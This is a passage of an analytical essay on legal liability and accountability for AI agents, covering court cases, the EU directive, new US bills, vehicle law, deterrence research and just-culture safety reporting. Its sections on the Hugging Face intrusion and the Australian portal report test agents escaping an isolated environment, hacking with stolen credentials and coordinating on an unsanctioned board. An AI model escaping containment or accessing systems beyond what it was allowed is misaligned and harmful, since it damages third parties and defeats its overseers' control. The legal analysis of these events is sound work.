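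When Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

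Dickinson Wright expects American courts to agree with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but they are not bound by it, since it is a Canadian tribunal's decision on a small claim. It was also an easy case, because the airline's website had the right answer and someone could have checked the chatbot against it. When an agent does something nobody has described in advance, there is more room to argue about what reasonable care would have been.

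California has written the tribunal's answer into law. AB 316, which became section 1714.46 of the Civil Code on 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It bars the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

AB 316 prevents both developers and users from defending themselves by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. But defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else was at fault, and the victims at the water plant would still have to prove negligence or a defect. A developer might also argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. That sounds like the forbidden defence, but it is also evidence about foreseeability, which the statute permits. Courts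 will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

### New rules on products and hacking

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, a point that is disputed in the United States. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, and earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

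If the water plant were in Europe, the people who fell ill would have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not carelessness. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refused. If technical complexity made the proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume a defect or a causal link once the victims had shown that the defect or link was likely. Such a presumption might have helped the plaintiffs in the Toyota cases, who blamed a software fault that would have left no trace.

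The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, or that develop as a product under its control continues to learn. But it can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude this defence, but where they keep it, Matthias's responsibility gap remains. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to people's property or personal data, and does not compensate companies. The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, so national law still governs claims based on fault.

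In the United States, bills have followed the hacking incidents of 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without authorisation, and intent is hard to prove when a company did not know about the intrusion. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the new bill would make operators liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them.

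The rule for developers is clearer than the rule for operators because it concerns what people knew and did. The operator rule, as MeriTalk describes it, requires the agent itself to be reckless, and it is unclear whether a program can be. Hawley seems to mean that the people using the agent must be reckless. In an opinion article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". The bill would be easier for courts to apply if it used those words.

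The bill would not help the people made ill by the water because it concerns only hacking. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier and broader proposal, would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could sue (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Congress has not passed either bill.

### Naming the responsible company in advance

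Lawyers normally work out who is liable after somebody has been hurt. For self-driving vehicles, some legislators have required a company to accept responsibility beforehand.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, prosecutors cannot charge her with an offence that arises from the way it drives, such as running a red light. She must still have insurance and make sure that children wear seat belts. If the car signals her to take over and gives her enough time to do so, her immunity ends when that time runs out.

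Responsibility for the driving therefore passes to the company along with the task. The regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, but the company doesn't stand trial for the red light. It is a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information from it, and the offence is more serious if someone dies as a result. Accident victims can claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 act, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A separate inspector investigates accidents to learn from them, without deciding who was to blame.

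The British act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because Uber's car in Tempe was a test vehicle that relied on a safety driver and would not have qualified for authorisation. If it had been authorised, prosecutors could not have charged her over how it drove, because it never asked her to take over in time. The act largely depends on regulations that the government is still writing, and in 2025 ministers were aiming to implement it in the second half of 2027.

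Until July 2026, police in California had no good way to deal with traffic violations by driverless taxis. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw an empty Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. A law called AB 1777 now lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can use the notice as evidence to restrict or suspend the company's permit, but the notice is not a fine.

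In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and paid a criminal fine of $500,000, and General Motors closed the taxi business. As with Toyota and Boeing, the criminal penalty was for deception. But the suspension immediately took the unsafe driving system off the road, much as a court does when it disqualifies an unsafe human driver.

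A similar rule at the water plant would require a company to apply for permission before an agent took over the dosing, and to answer for every dose. The managers, the vendor and the developer would have to decide which of them would apply. They might find that none of them was willing, which would be useful to know before the agent started work.

### Contracts that move liability to the customer

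Outside vehicle law, companies mostly settle liability by contract, usually one written by the vendor. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Such a term binds only the parties to the contract, so the people who fell ill can still sue the vendor. In Europe, the new directive prevents manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people. But if the contract requires the water company to reimburse the vendor for any claims, the company will ultimately pay for a defect in a model it cannot inspect or change.

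The term would be reasonable for some mistakes. The water company decides which tools the agent has, how many meters there are and whether a shut-off valve can override it. If the company removes the valve and this causes an outbreak, it should pay. That makes less sense if the developer replaces the model overnight and the new one interprets alarms differently. Elish's moral crumple zone describes individual operators, but a small company that signs these terms can be in much the same position.

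### When several companies' agents act together

A contract cannot settle who pays when the agents belong to companies that have no contract between them. Suppose the water plant's agent orders chlorine from a supplier's agent, which substitutes a weaker solution and mentions the change in a delivery note. The plant's agent reads the quantity in the note but not the concentration, and sets the pumps for the usual strength. Each agent does roughly what its owner bought it to do, but the town's water is unsafe.

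Courts have dealt with uncertain causes before. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and one of them hit him in the eye, but he could not tell which. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. This rule works because both hunters had been careless. In the chlorine example, perhaps neither company was careless. The harm may have come from the interaction between their agents, as in the accidents without component failures that led Leveson to develop STAMP. The panel that Keith reported on also considered open-source models that several parties have modified, where it may be just as hard to decide whose change caused the harm.

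Sometimes nobody knows whose agents caused the harm. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced the RubyGems software registry to pause signups. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the package names contained "oai", according to Dickinson Wright. OpenAI said it was investigating. An agent that left no such clue might have no identifiable owner, in which case no liability rule would help the victim.

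### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a simpler test because OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by the nonprofit METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

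Hugging Face said the agents were seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it indicated that it would not sue, and Nvidia agreed to buy it in September. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), explained in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) that he had decided somebody else should sue.

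#### The nonprofit's lawsuit

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, using California's unfair competition law to invoke the state's computer crime law. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

LASST's biggest difficulty may be showing that it has the right to sue, since as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. California requires private plaintiffs in unfair competition cases to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court eased that requirement in 2023 by letting a medical association count the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy, so LASST may be able to make a similar argument.

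AB 316 may also help LASST less than it hopes. The section applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but these agents harmed Hugging Face. Even if the section applies, LASST must still show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed the systems or knowingly caused the access. Barring the defense that the agents acted by themselves doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

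#### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general have more power and can sue without having been injured themselves. In August, a coalition that included the Iowa Attorney General demanded more openness from OpenAI about the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with a subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

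In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted wrongfully by deciding to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable." This lets him avoid the question of what the agents intended or what OpenAI knew about the attack itself. He sues for public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community, and unfair competition, which includes misleading the public about safety.

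OpenAI has told California that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. This helps the company in LASST's lawsuit because it suggests that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion, but it hurts the company in California's lawsuit because it suggests that nobody was watching properly. In STAMP's terms, OpenAI was a controller without the feedback it needed, and under California's theory it could be penalised for lacking that feedback.

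According to California Attorney General Bonta's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. SGGP, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of them public.

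In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that is a reason to investigate them too, but it is a poor defence against the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing.

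California wants a court order to make OpenAI's testing safe, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If every loss of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements. In an earlier California case over pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million. If the state's lawsuit ends the same way, the penalty will depend more on deception than on how dangerous the test was.

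#### Who has answered so far

OpenAI has done a fair amount of explaining, but nobody outside the company has yet imposed a formal penalty.

| Who has called OpenAI to account | How | Result by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack | Indicated that it would not sue |
| METR | Investigated the agents' conduct | Published its findings |
| LASST | Sued for an order to stop further intrusions | No ruling |
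| California's attorney general | Subpoena, then a lawsuit | No ruling; the state says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered |
| Other state attorneys general | Demanded information | Several investigations under way |
| US Senate subcommittee | Held a hearing on rogue AI | The Hawley–Murphy bill, not yet law |

OpenAI has also imposed consequences on itself. After more incidents came to light, it announced a pause in training its latest models, and according to Dickinson Wright it held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These steps probably did more for safety than the lawsuits have so far, but they are voluntary, and OpenAI can decide when to end them. At the Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal made the same objection to the White House's voluntary safety pledge, saying that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability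 and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

No one at OpenAI has been charged over the intrusion. Florida sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally on 1 June, but that was before the attack and over ChatGPT's dangers to its users, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Florida has since asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

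### The Australian government portal

The breach of an Australian government portal is a harder case because the victims are in another country. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright says one of the targets was a website containing health information. Bonta cites the breach in his lawsuit as evidence that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, but he does not seek damages for the Australian government or for anyone whose records the agents read.

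Most countries' hacking laws, like America's, depend on what a person knew or intended. Australia's federal Criminal Code is unusual in letting prosecutors establish a company's intention by proving that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. Bonta has made a very similar claim, that the Hugging Face attack resulted from an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. But prosecutors would also have to attribute the intrusion to an employee, agent or officer of the company. An AI agent is probably none of these, so they would need to argue that the engineers who ran the test caused the intrusion.

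The government body that held the records may have to answer for the breach before OpenAI does. Under Australia's privacy law, a federal agency must notify the people affected if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm, even if the agency did nothing to provoke the attack. Those people would then hear first from the agency, and would have to work out for themselves whether they could claim anything from OpenAI.

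### Three ways to fill the gaps

#### The owner of the dog

In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, Harvard security expert Bruce Schneier compares an AI agent to a dog. The owner is responsible for a bite and can't excuse himself by saying that the dog "went rogue". Dog-bite law varies by state, however. California makes owners liable for any bite, while in some other states liability depends on whether the owner had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. The Hawley–Murphy rule for developers resembles the second kind, and neither kind of rule settles whether an agent's "owner" is its developer or its user.

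#### Attribution without personhood

A court could treat an agent's acts as those of an employee of the company running it, without giving the agent rights or assets. The victims at the water plant would then have to show only that a careful foreman would not have cut the dose, so replacing the foreman with an agent would not weaken their claim. Courts would still have to decide whether to hold the agent to the standard of a careful person or the possibly higher standard of a careful machine.

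#### Compulsory insurance

The panel that Keith reported on discussed an insurance scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and limits how much they have to pay. The scheme would compensate victims even if the company at fault went bankrupt. However, the public would bear the costs above the limit in the worst accidents, and insurers have few past losses on which to base their prices. Insurers could also require safeguards, for example by refusing to cover the water plant until its managers fitted an independent shut-off valve.

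## Does the threat of sanctions make people and organisations safer?

If the law always made somebody pay when an AI agent added too little disinfectant to a town's water, the victims of an outbreak would be better off. The water would be safer only if the prospect of paying changed what somebody did beforehand.

Deterring people is one of several things that a sanction may do.

| What a sanction may do | Example | Must the controller itself mind the penalty? |
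|---|---|---|
| Deter | A foreman checks the chlorine because he fears prosecution | Yes |
| Remove the unfit | A regulator withdraws a licence or grounds an aircraft | No |
| Compensate | An insurer pays the people who fell ill | No |
| Make an organisation gather information | A hospital studies the lawsuits against it | No, but the organisation must |

Regulators can take a dangerous machine out of service even if it doesn't care about being penalised, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX and California did when it suspended Cruise's permits. Only deterrence requires the controller to care, so what a town loses by replacing its foreman with an AI agent depends largely on how well deterrence worked on the foreman.

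Removal works best when a few people cause much of the trouble. In *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints*, Marie Bismark and colleagues (2013) studied nearly 19,000 formal complaints against Australian doctors and found that 3% of doctors attracted 49% of them. A complaint doesn't prove a fault, and some specialities attract more complaints than others, but a regulator would still know where to look first. Every copy of an AI agent's model, however, has the same faults, so a regulator would have to withdraw the model from every plant that uses it.

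Lawsuits can also produce safety information. In the 1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began having doctors read insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. About a third of the first 1,541 claims involved breathing problems, and the reviewers thought that better monitoring would have prevented many of them. But liability can make an organisation avoid looking for problems, as with the water company that never tests its operators.

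### When a precaution pays

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard theory of deterrence by liability in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). A company's expected liability is the chance that it will have to pay, multiplied by the amount. The company takes a precaution if doing so costs less than the resulting fall in expected liability.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a second chlorine meter would cost the water company 1,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of an outbreak from 1% to 0.5%. If an outbreak would do 1,000,000 of harm, the meter would prevent 5,000 of expected harm a year, five times its cost, so the town should want it. But the company's saving depends on how often it has to pay for the outbreaks it causes.

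| Share of outbreaks the company pays for | Expected liability without the meter | Expected liability with it | Saving | Does it buy the meter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| 30% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | Yes |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Indifferent |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | No |

The danger to the town is the same in every row. As the previous section explained, people harmed by an AI agent may have to prove more than people harmed by a careless foreman. If this extra burden cut the share from 30% to 10%, the company would stop paying for the meter when the agent took over.

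Courts could in theory make up for rare liability with larger awards. If the company pays after only one outbreak in ten, an award of 10,000,000 would restore the full incentive, but the company may not have that much. Shavell called this *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company has 500,000 to lose and pays after 30% of outbreaks, fitting the meter would reduce its expected liability by only 750, so it would go without it.

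Insurance removes the incentive to install a second meter if the premium is the same either way. An insurer can restore that incentive by charging less for a plant with two meters.

These figures assume that the company pays whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a company that fits the meter might owe nothing, because the court would find that it had taken reasonable care. The meter would then save the whole expected liability, which is 3,000 at a share of 30% and 1,000 at 10%. A negligence rule can therefore give a stronger incentive than strict liability, but only if the company expects a court to treat the missing meter as careless. There is little settled practice in supervising AI agents to base that expectation on.

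#### Slips, and controllers that don't mind

Shavell's theory is about choices, but many accidents begin with an unintended slip. At Angrois, the train driver Francisco Garzón lost track of where he was during a phone call. He had not chosen to risk his passengers' lives, and the threat of a longer prison sentence would not have helped him keep track.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether the threat of punishment can make inattentive people more careful. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international network of airlines, regulators and unions, quotes both sides. The American Law Institute's commentary on its Model Penal Code (1962) argued that the prospect of conviction gives people an extra motive to take care before they act. Robinson and Grall (1983) replied that negligent people are unaware of the risk, so they arguably don't deserve blame and can't be deterred.

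The commentary's argument is convincing for choices people make before the slip. An operator can decide not to drink before a shift, and a pilot can refuse to fly when exhausted. But employers also make many of these choices. Garzón's employer, for example, required him to answer the phone.

An AI agent that is indifferent to penalties does not weigh them against the cost of a precaution, as people do in Shavell's model, so the company that deploys it has to. This makes no difference to precautions the company already chose, such as meters and valves. The loss is in precautions that only someone on site would think of, such as taking an extra sample because the water looks odd. A foreman may take that sample partly because his job is at stake. If an agent has replaced him, the company must foresee the situation and build in the check. But a foreman also has private reasons to skip checks,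 and the threat of prosecution did not stop Walkerton's staff from making up readings.

### Does the fear of lawsuits make doctors safer?

Researchers have studied the deterrent effect of liability most closely in American medicine, where states changed their malpractice laws at different times. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared doctors' exposure to lawsuits with the quality of their care.

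| Outcome | Studies | No association found | Some association found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7, limited evidence |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5, limited evidence |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators | 12 | 7 | 5, in some analyses |

The reviewers concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. An editorial in the same issue, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), cautions that the reviewers may have missed a real effect by pooling subtle changes in the law with measures such as premiums and claims. Doctors also tend to know little about the law and not to respond to real differences in their liability risk. A doctor who hasn't heard of a reform won't change her behaviour in response, so a study of that reform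 can't show how she would respond to a threat she knew about.

The threat is also weak in practice. In a 2015 review for the law journal Jotwell, Nora Freeman Engstrom noted that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six claims with merit receives no payment. On these figures, doctors or their insurers pay after fewer than 2% of negligent injuries. In Shavell's calculation, a precaution that prevents 5,000 of expected harm would then reduce expected liability by only about 83. Insurance reduces that saving further, because a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on her own record.

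*Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* reports that many invalid malpractice claims succeed, and that the amount paid may depend more on the severity of the injury than on the quality of care. Most doctors are careful for reasons that have little to do with damages, so their behaviour may not change much when the law changes.

#### Evidence that liability matters a little

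One study of medical malpractice law did find a substantial effect. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that did not. According to Engstrom, who reviewed the working paper, avoidable hospital injuries rose gradually by 10% to 15% in the states with caps, but deaths did not noticeably increase. The published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), also associates caps with more preventable harm. But the injury figures came from billing records, and something other than the caps may have changed in those states.

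Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, found no decline in quality after states capped damages, but they did find signs that care improved when a state began to judge doctors by a higher clinical standard. One way to reconcile these results with the review is that a clear standard of care may influence doctors more than the size of a potential award.

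Liability can also lead doctors to take precautions that protect themselves without helping the patient. American soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families could, and so could soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, estimated the effect of being able to sue by studying closures of base hospitals, which moved patients between the two systems. Hospital spending on inpatients was about 5% lower when the patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The wider evidence on spending is mixed. *Defensive healthcare practice* cites a review in which about half the studies of malpractice reform found lower spending and the rest found no significant effect.

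Studies of road accidents are no more conclusive. Engstrom describes nearly a dozen attempts to find out whether drivers became less careful after a no-fault scheme reduced their liability. Some researchers found a marked rise in deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, while others found no effect in American states.

### Certainty and severity

In Shavell's calculation, a 10% chance of paying 1,000,000 deters as well as a certainty of paying 100,000. But criminologists have found that offenders don't treat the two alike. Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the risk of arrest deters crime much better than a longer sentence does.

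Longer sentences do deter some crime. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied a California law that imposed 25 years to life for a third felony after two serious ones. They compared people convicted of two serious crimes with people tried for two but convicted of only one. Arrests were 17% to 20% lower among those facing the harsher sentence, a modest reduction given the threat of life in prison.

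Speed cameras impose a small fine that is almost certain. Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, found 28 studies that had counted crashes. All recorded fewer crashes near the cameras, with reductions of 8% to 49%. The studies were not randomised, and authorities often put cameras where there has just been an unusually bad year, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

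The best evidence on organisations comes from workplace inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares workplaces that California's safety regulator chose at random to inspect with similar ones. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the workplaces chosen for inspection, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. An inspection brings advice as well as the risk of a fine, so the comparison can't show which helped.

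Publicity also deters violations, and seems to do so even at companies that are not its target. From 2009, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued a press release when a penalty reached about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared cases just above and just below that amount. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He estimated that the agency would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same reduction.

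#### Prosecutions

Safety prosecutions are too rare for similar comparisons, so most of the research covers corporate offending in general. In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues combined these studies and found little consistent effect from punishment alone. The effect was clearer when authorities combined several measures, such as inspections, penalties and guidance.

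Individual executives seldom face trial over safety. In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Five years later, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, of conspiring to break mine safety standards, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. The jury acquitted him of charges over false statements, so unlike Toyota and Boeing, he was punished for unsafe conduct rather than deception. Prosecutors could charge him over safety because American law makes it a crime for a mine operator to wilfully break a safety standard.

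A single conviction can't show whether other mine owners took more care. But it does suggest that a rule requiring the independent shut-off valve at the water plant would make it easier to prosecute the managers for removing it. Prosecutors would only have to prove that the managers knowingly broke the rule, rather than that they were criminally careless. An inspector could also see whether the valve was there, which would make the penalty more certain.

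### When having to explain oneself helps

Accountability can influence people without any fine or prison sentence. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychological experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. The audience also has to be of a certain kind:

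- People don't know what it wants to hear.
- It cares about accuracy, and about how they decided more than how things turned out.
- It is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

Other kinds of accountability can make judgement worse. People who know what their audience prefers tend to agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

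The operator at the water plant would work under few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions if her manager openly disliked interruptions to the dosing and asked questions only after something had gone wrong. A weekly review of a few randomly chosen approvals, including good ones, would fit them better. It would also resemble Skitka's experiment, in which students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy. A criminal trial is a poor substitute because it usually takes place only after a bad outcome.

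### Why safety scientists distrust blame

Leveson argues that blame is a legal or moral concept and that engineers have no objective way to decide which of an accident's many causes deserves it. Investigators who look for someone to blame tend to stop when they find someone. She found that most reports on recent aerospace accidents involving software went no further than the operators' errors, without explaining why the operators had made them or why the software's requirements had called for unsafe behaviour.

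She also thinks that a person's share of the blame is a bad guide to prevention. Engineers should start with the measures that will prevent the most losses, whoever was at fault. At Angrois, even if Garzón deserved all the blame, the railway's best remedy was still a beacon that brakes the train.

Leveson's *Safety-III* describes a nurse who did not give a patient a drug he needed before an operation. The operation was new to the hospital, and nobody had told the nurse that she had to give the drug, which she had never had to do in similar cases. The doctor was confused too, the electronic record did not say whose job it was, and no procedure required anyone to check. The omission happened three times before anyone investigated it with Leveson's methods. Punishing the nurse would have left the job unassigned, though Leveson also warns that withholding blame alone would not have prevented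 the next case.

She advises managers to ask why an accident happened rather than who caused it. She also advises against blaming managers instead of the nurse, because this can end an investigation just as early.

Blame can also stop people from reporting problems. Leveson cites cases where agencies rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Reported incidents fell, but serious accidents increased, because people hid the minor events that investigators might have learned from.

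Prosecution can discourage people from reporting incidents. In December 1998, an airliner abandoned its takeoff from Amsterdam because a towed aircraft was crossing the runway. The crew stopped in time and nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, writes that incident reports from Dutch controllers then fell by about half. If so, the prosecution left the people running Dutch air traffic control with less information about a system that had just nearly caused a disaster.

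### Reporting with and without legal protection

Denmark changed its law in August 2001 to encourage aviation staff to report incidents. Staff who report an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for it, unless it was an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Officials may not reveal who made the report. Staff who fail to report can be punished, so the law still uses the threat of punishment, but mainly to stop people from hiding mistakes.

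Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN. The like-for-like increase is smaller. The old reports were about aircraft coming too close together, and reports of that kind rose roughly threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports by flight crews rose by more than 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented at a conference.

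Denmark made reporting compulsory and gave reporters immunity at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the rise in reports came from the immunity. The figures also measure reporting rather than safety. But the reports did reveal many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authorities acted on them.

The United States has run a similar system since 1976. NASA collects the reports, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of James Reason's 1997 book on organisational accidents, sets out the terms. The FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes and accidents. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and an average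 of more than 2,500 a month in 1995.

British Airways offers better evidence that reporting improves safety. The airline told crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident, and the rate of reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. The number of reports in the two most dangerous categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995, when it should have risen if crews had only become more willing to report. But the airline had no comparison group. Reason also describes a Swedish workplace scheme that produced more suggestions for improvement without significantly reducing accidents.

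Legal protection doesn't persuade everyone to report safety problems. In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law protects people who report, 33% said they had withheld or under-reported safety information. In an earlier survey of Australian pilots, 53% said the same. The surveys can't show whether the law explains the difference. Ivaldi, Bracco and Scala also note in *Moving Beyond the Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that staff may keep quiet because their peers would tease or judge them, even if their managers would not.

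At the water plant, the operator's mistakes are an important source of information about the agent. Suppose she approves a bad dose at 3 a.m., notices ten minutes later and corrects it. If she expects a reprimand, she may not mention it, and the managers will keep believing that the agent proposes safe doses. The agent's logs can supply some of the missing information. British Airways similarly scans the flight recorder data from every flight for unsafe events, while keeping the crews' names from managers. But a log records only that the operator approved the dose, and she may be the only one who knows that she did so without looking.

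### What a just culture still punishes

Reason considers a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable, because a few unsafe acts are reckless or malicious and leaving them unpunished would look unfair to everyone else. He proposes a *just culture*, in which people can report honest mistakes without fear but know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In his foreword to GAIN's guide, he estimates that organisations judge as culpable only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events.

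The guide distinguishes four kinds of behaviour. An error is unintended. A negligent person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed, a reckless person sees an obvious risk and takes it without justification, and a wilful violator foresees the result and goes ahead. A just culture punishes recklessness and wilful violations but does not normally punish errors. The version GAIN recommends doesn't punish ordinary negligence either. The severity of the outcome shouldn't matter, since two people who take the same risk deserve the same treatment even if only one causes harm.

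Reason gives two tests for hard cases. In the substitution test, devised by Neil Johnston, investigators ask whether someone else with similar training and experience would probably have done the same in the circumstances. If so, blame only hides faults in the system. In the foresight test, they ask whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely, such as working while drunk or using equipment known to be unsuitable.

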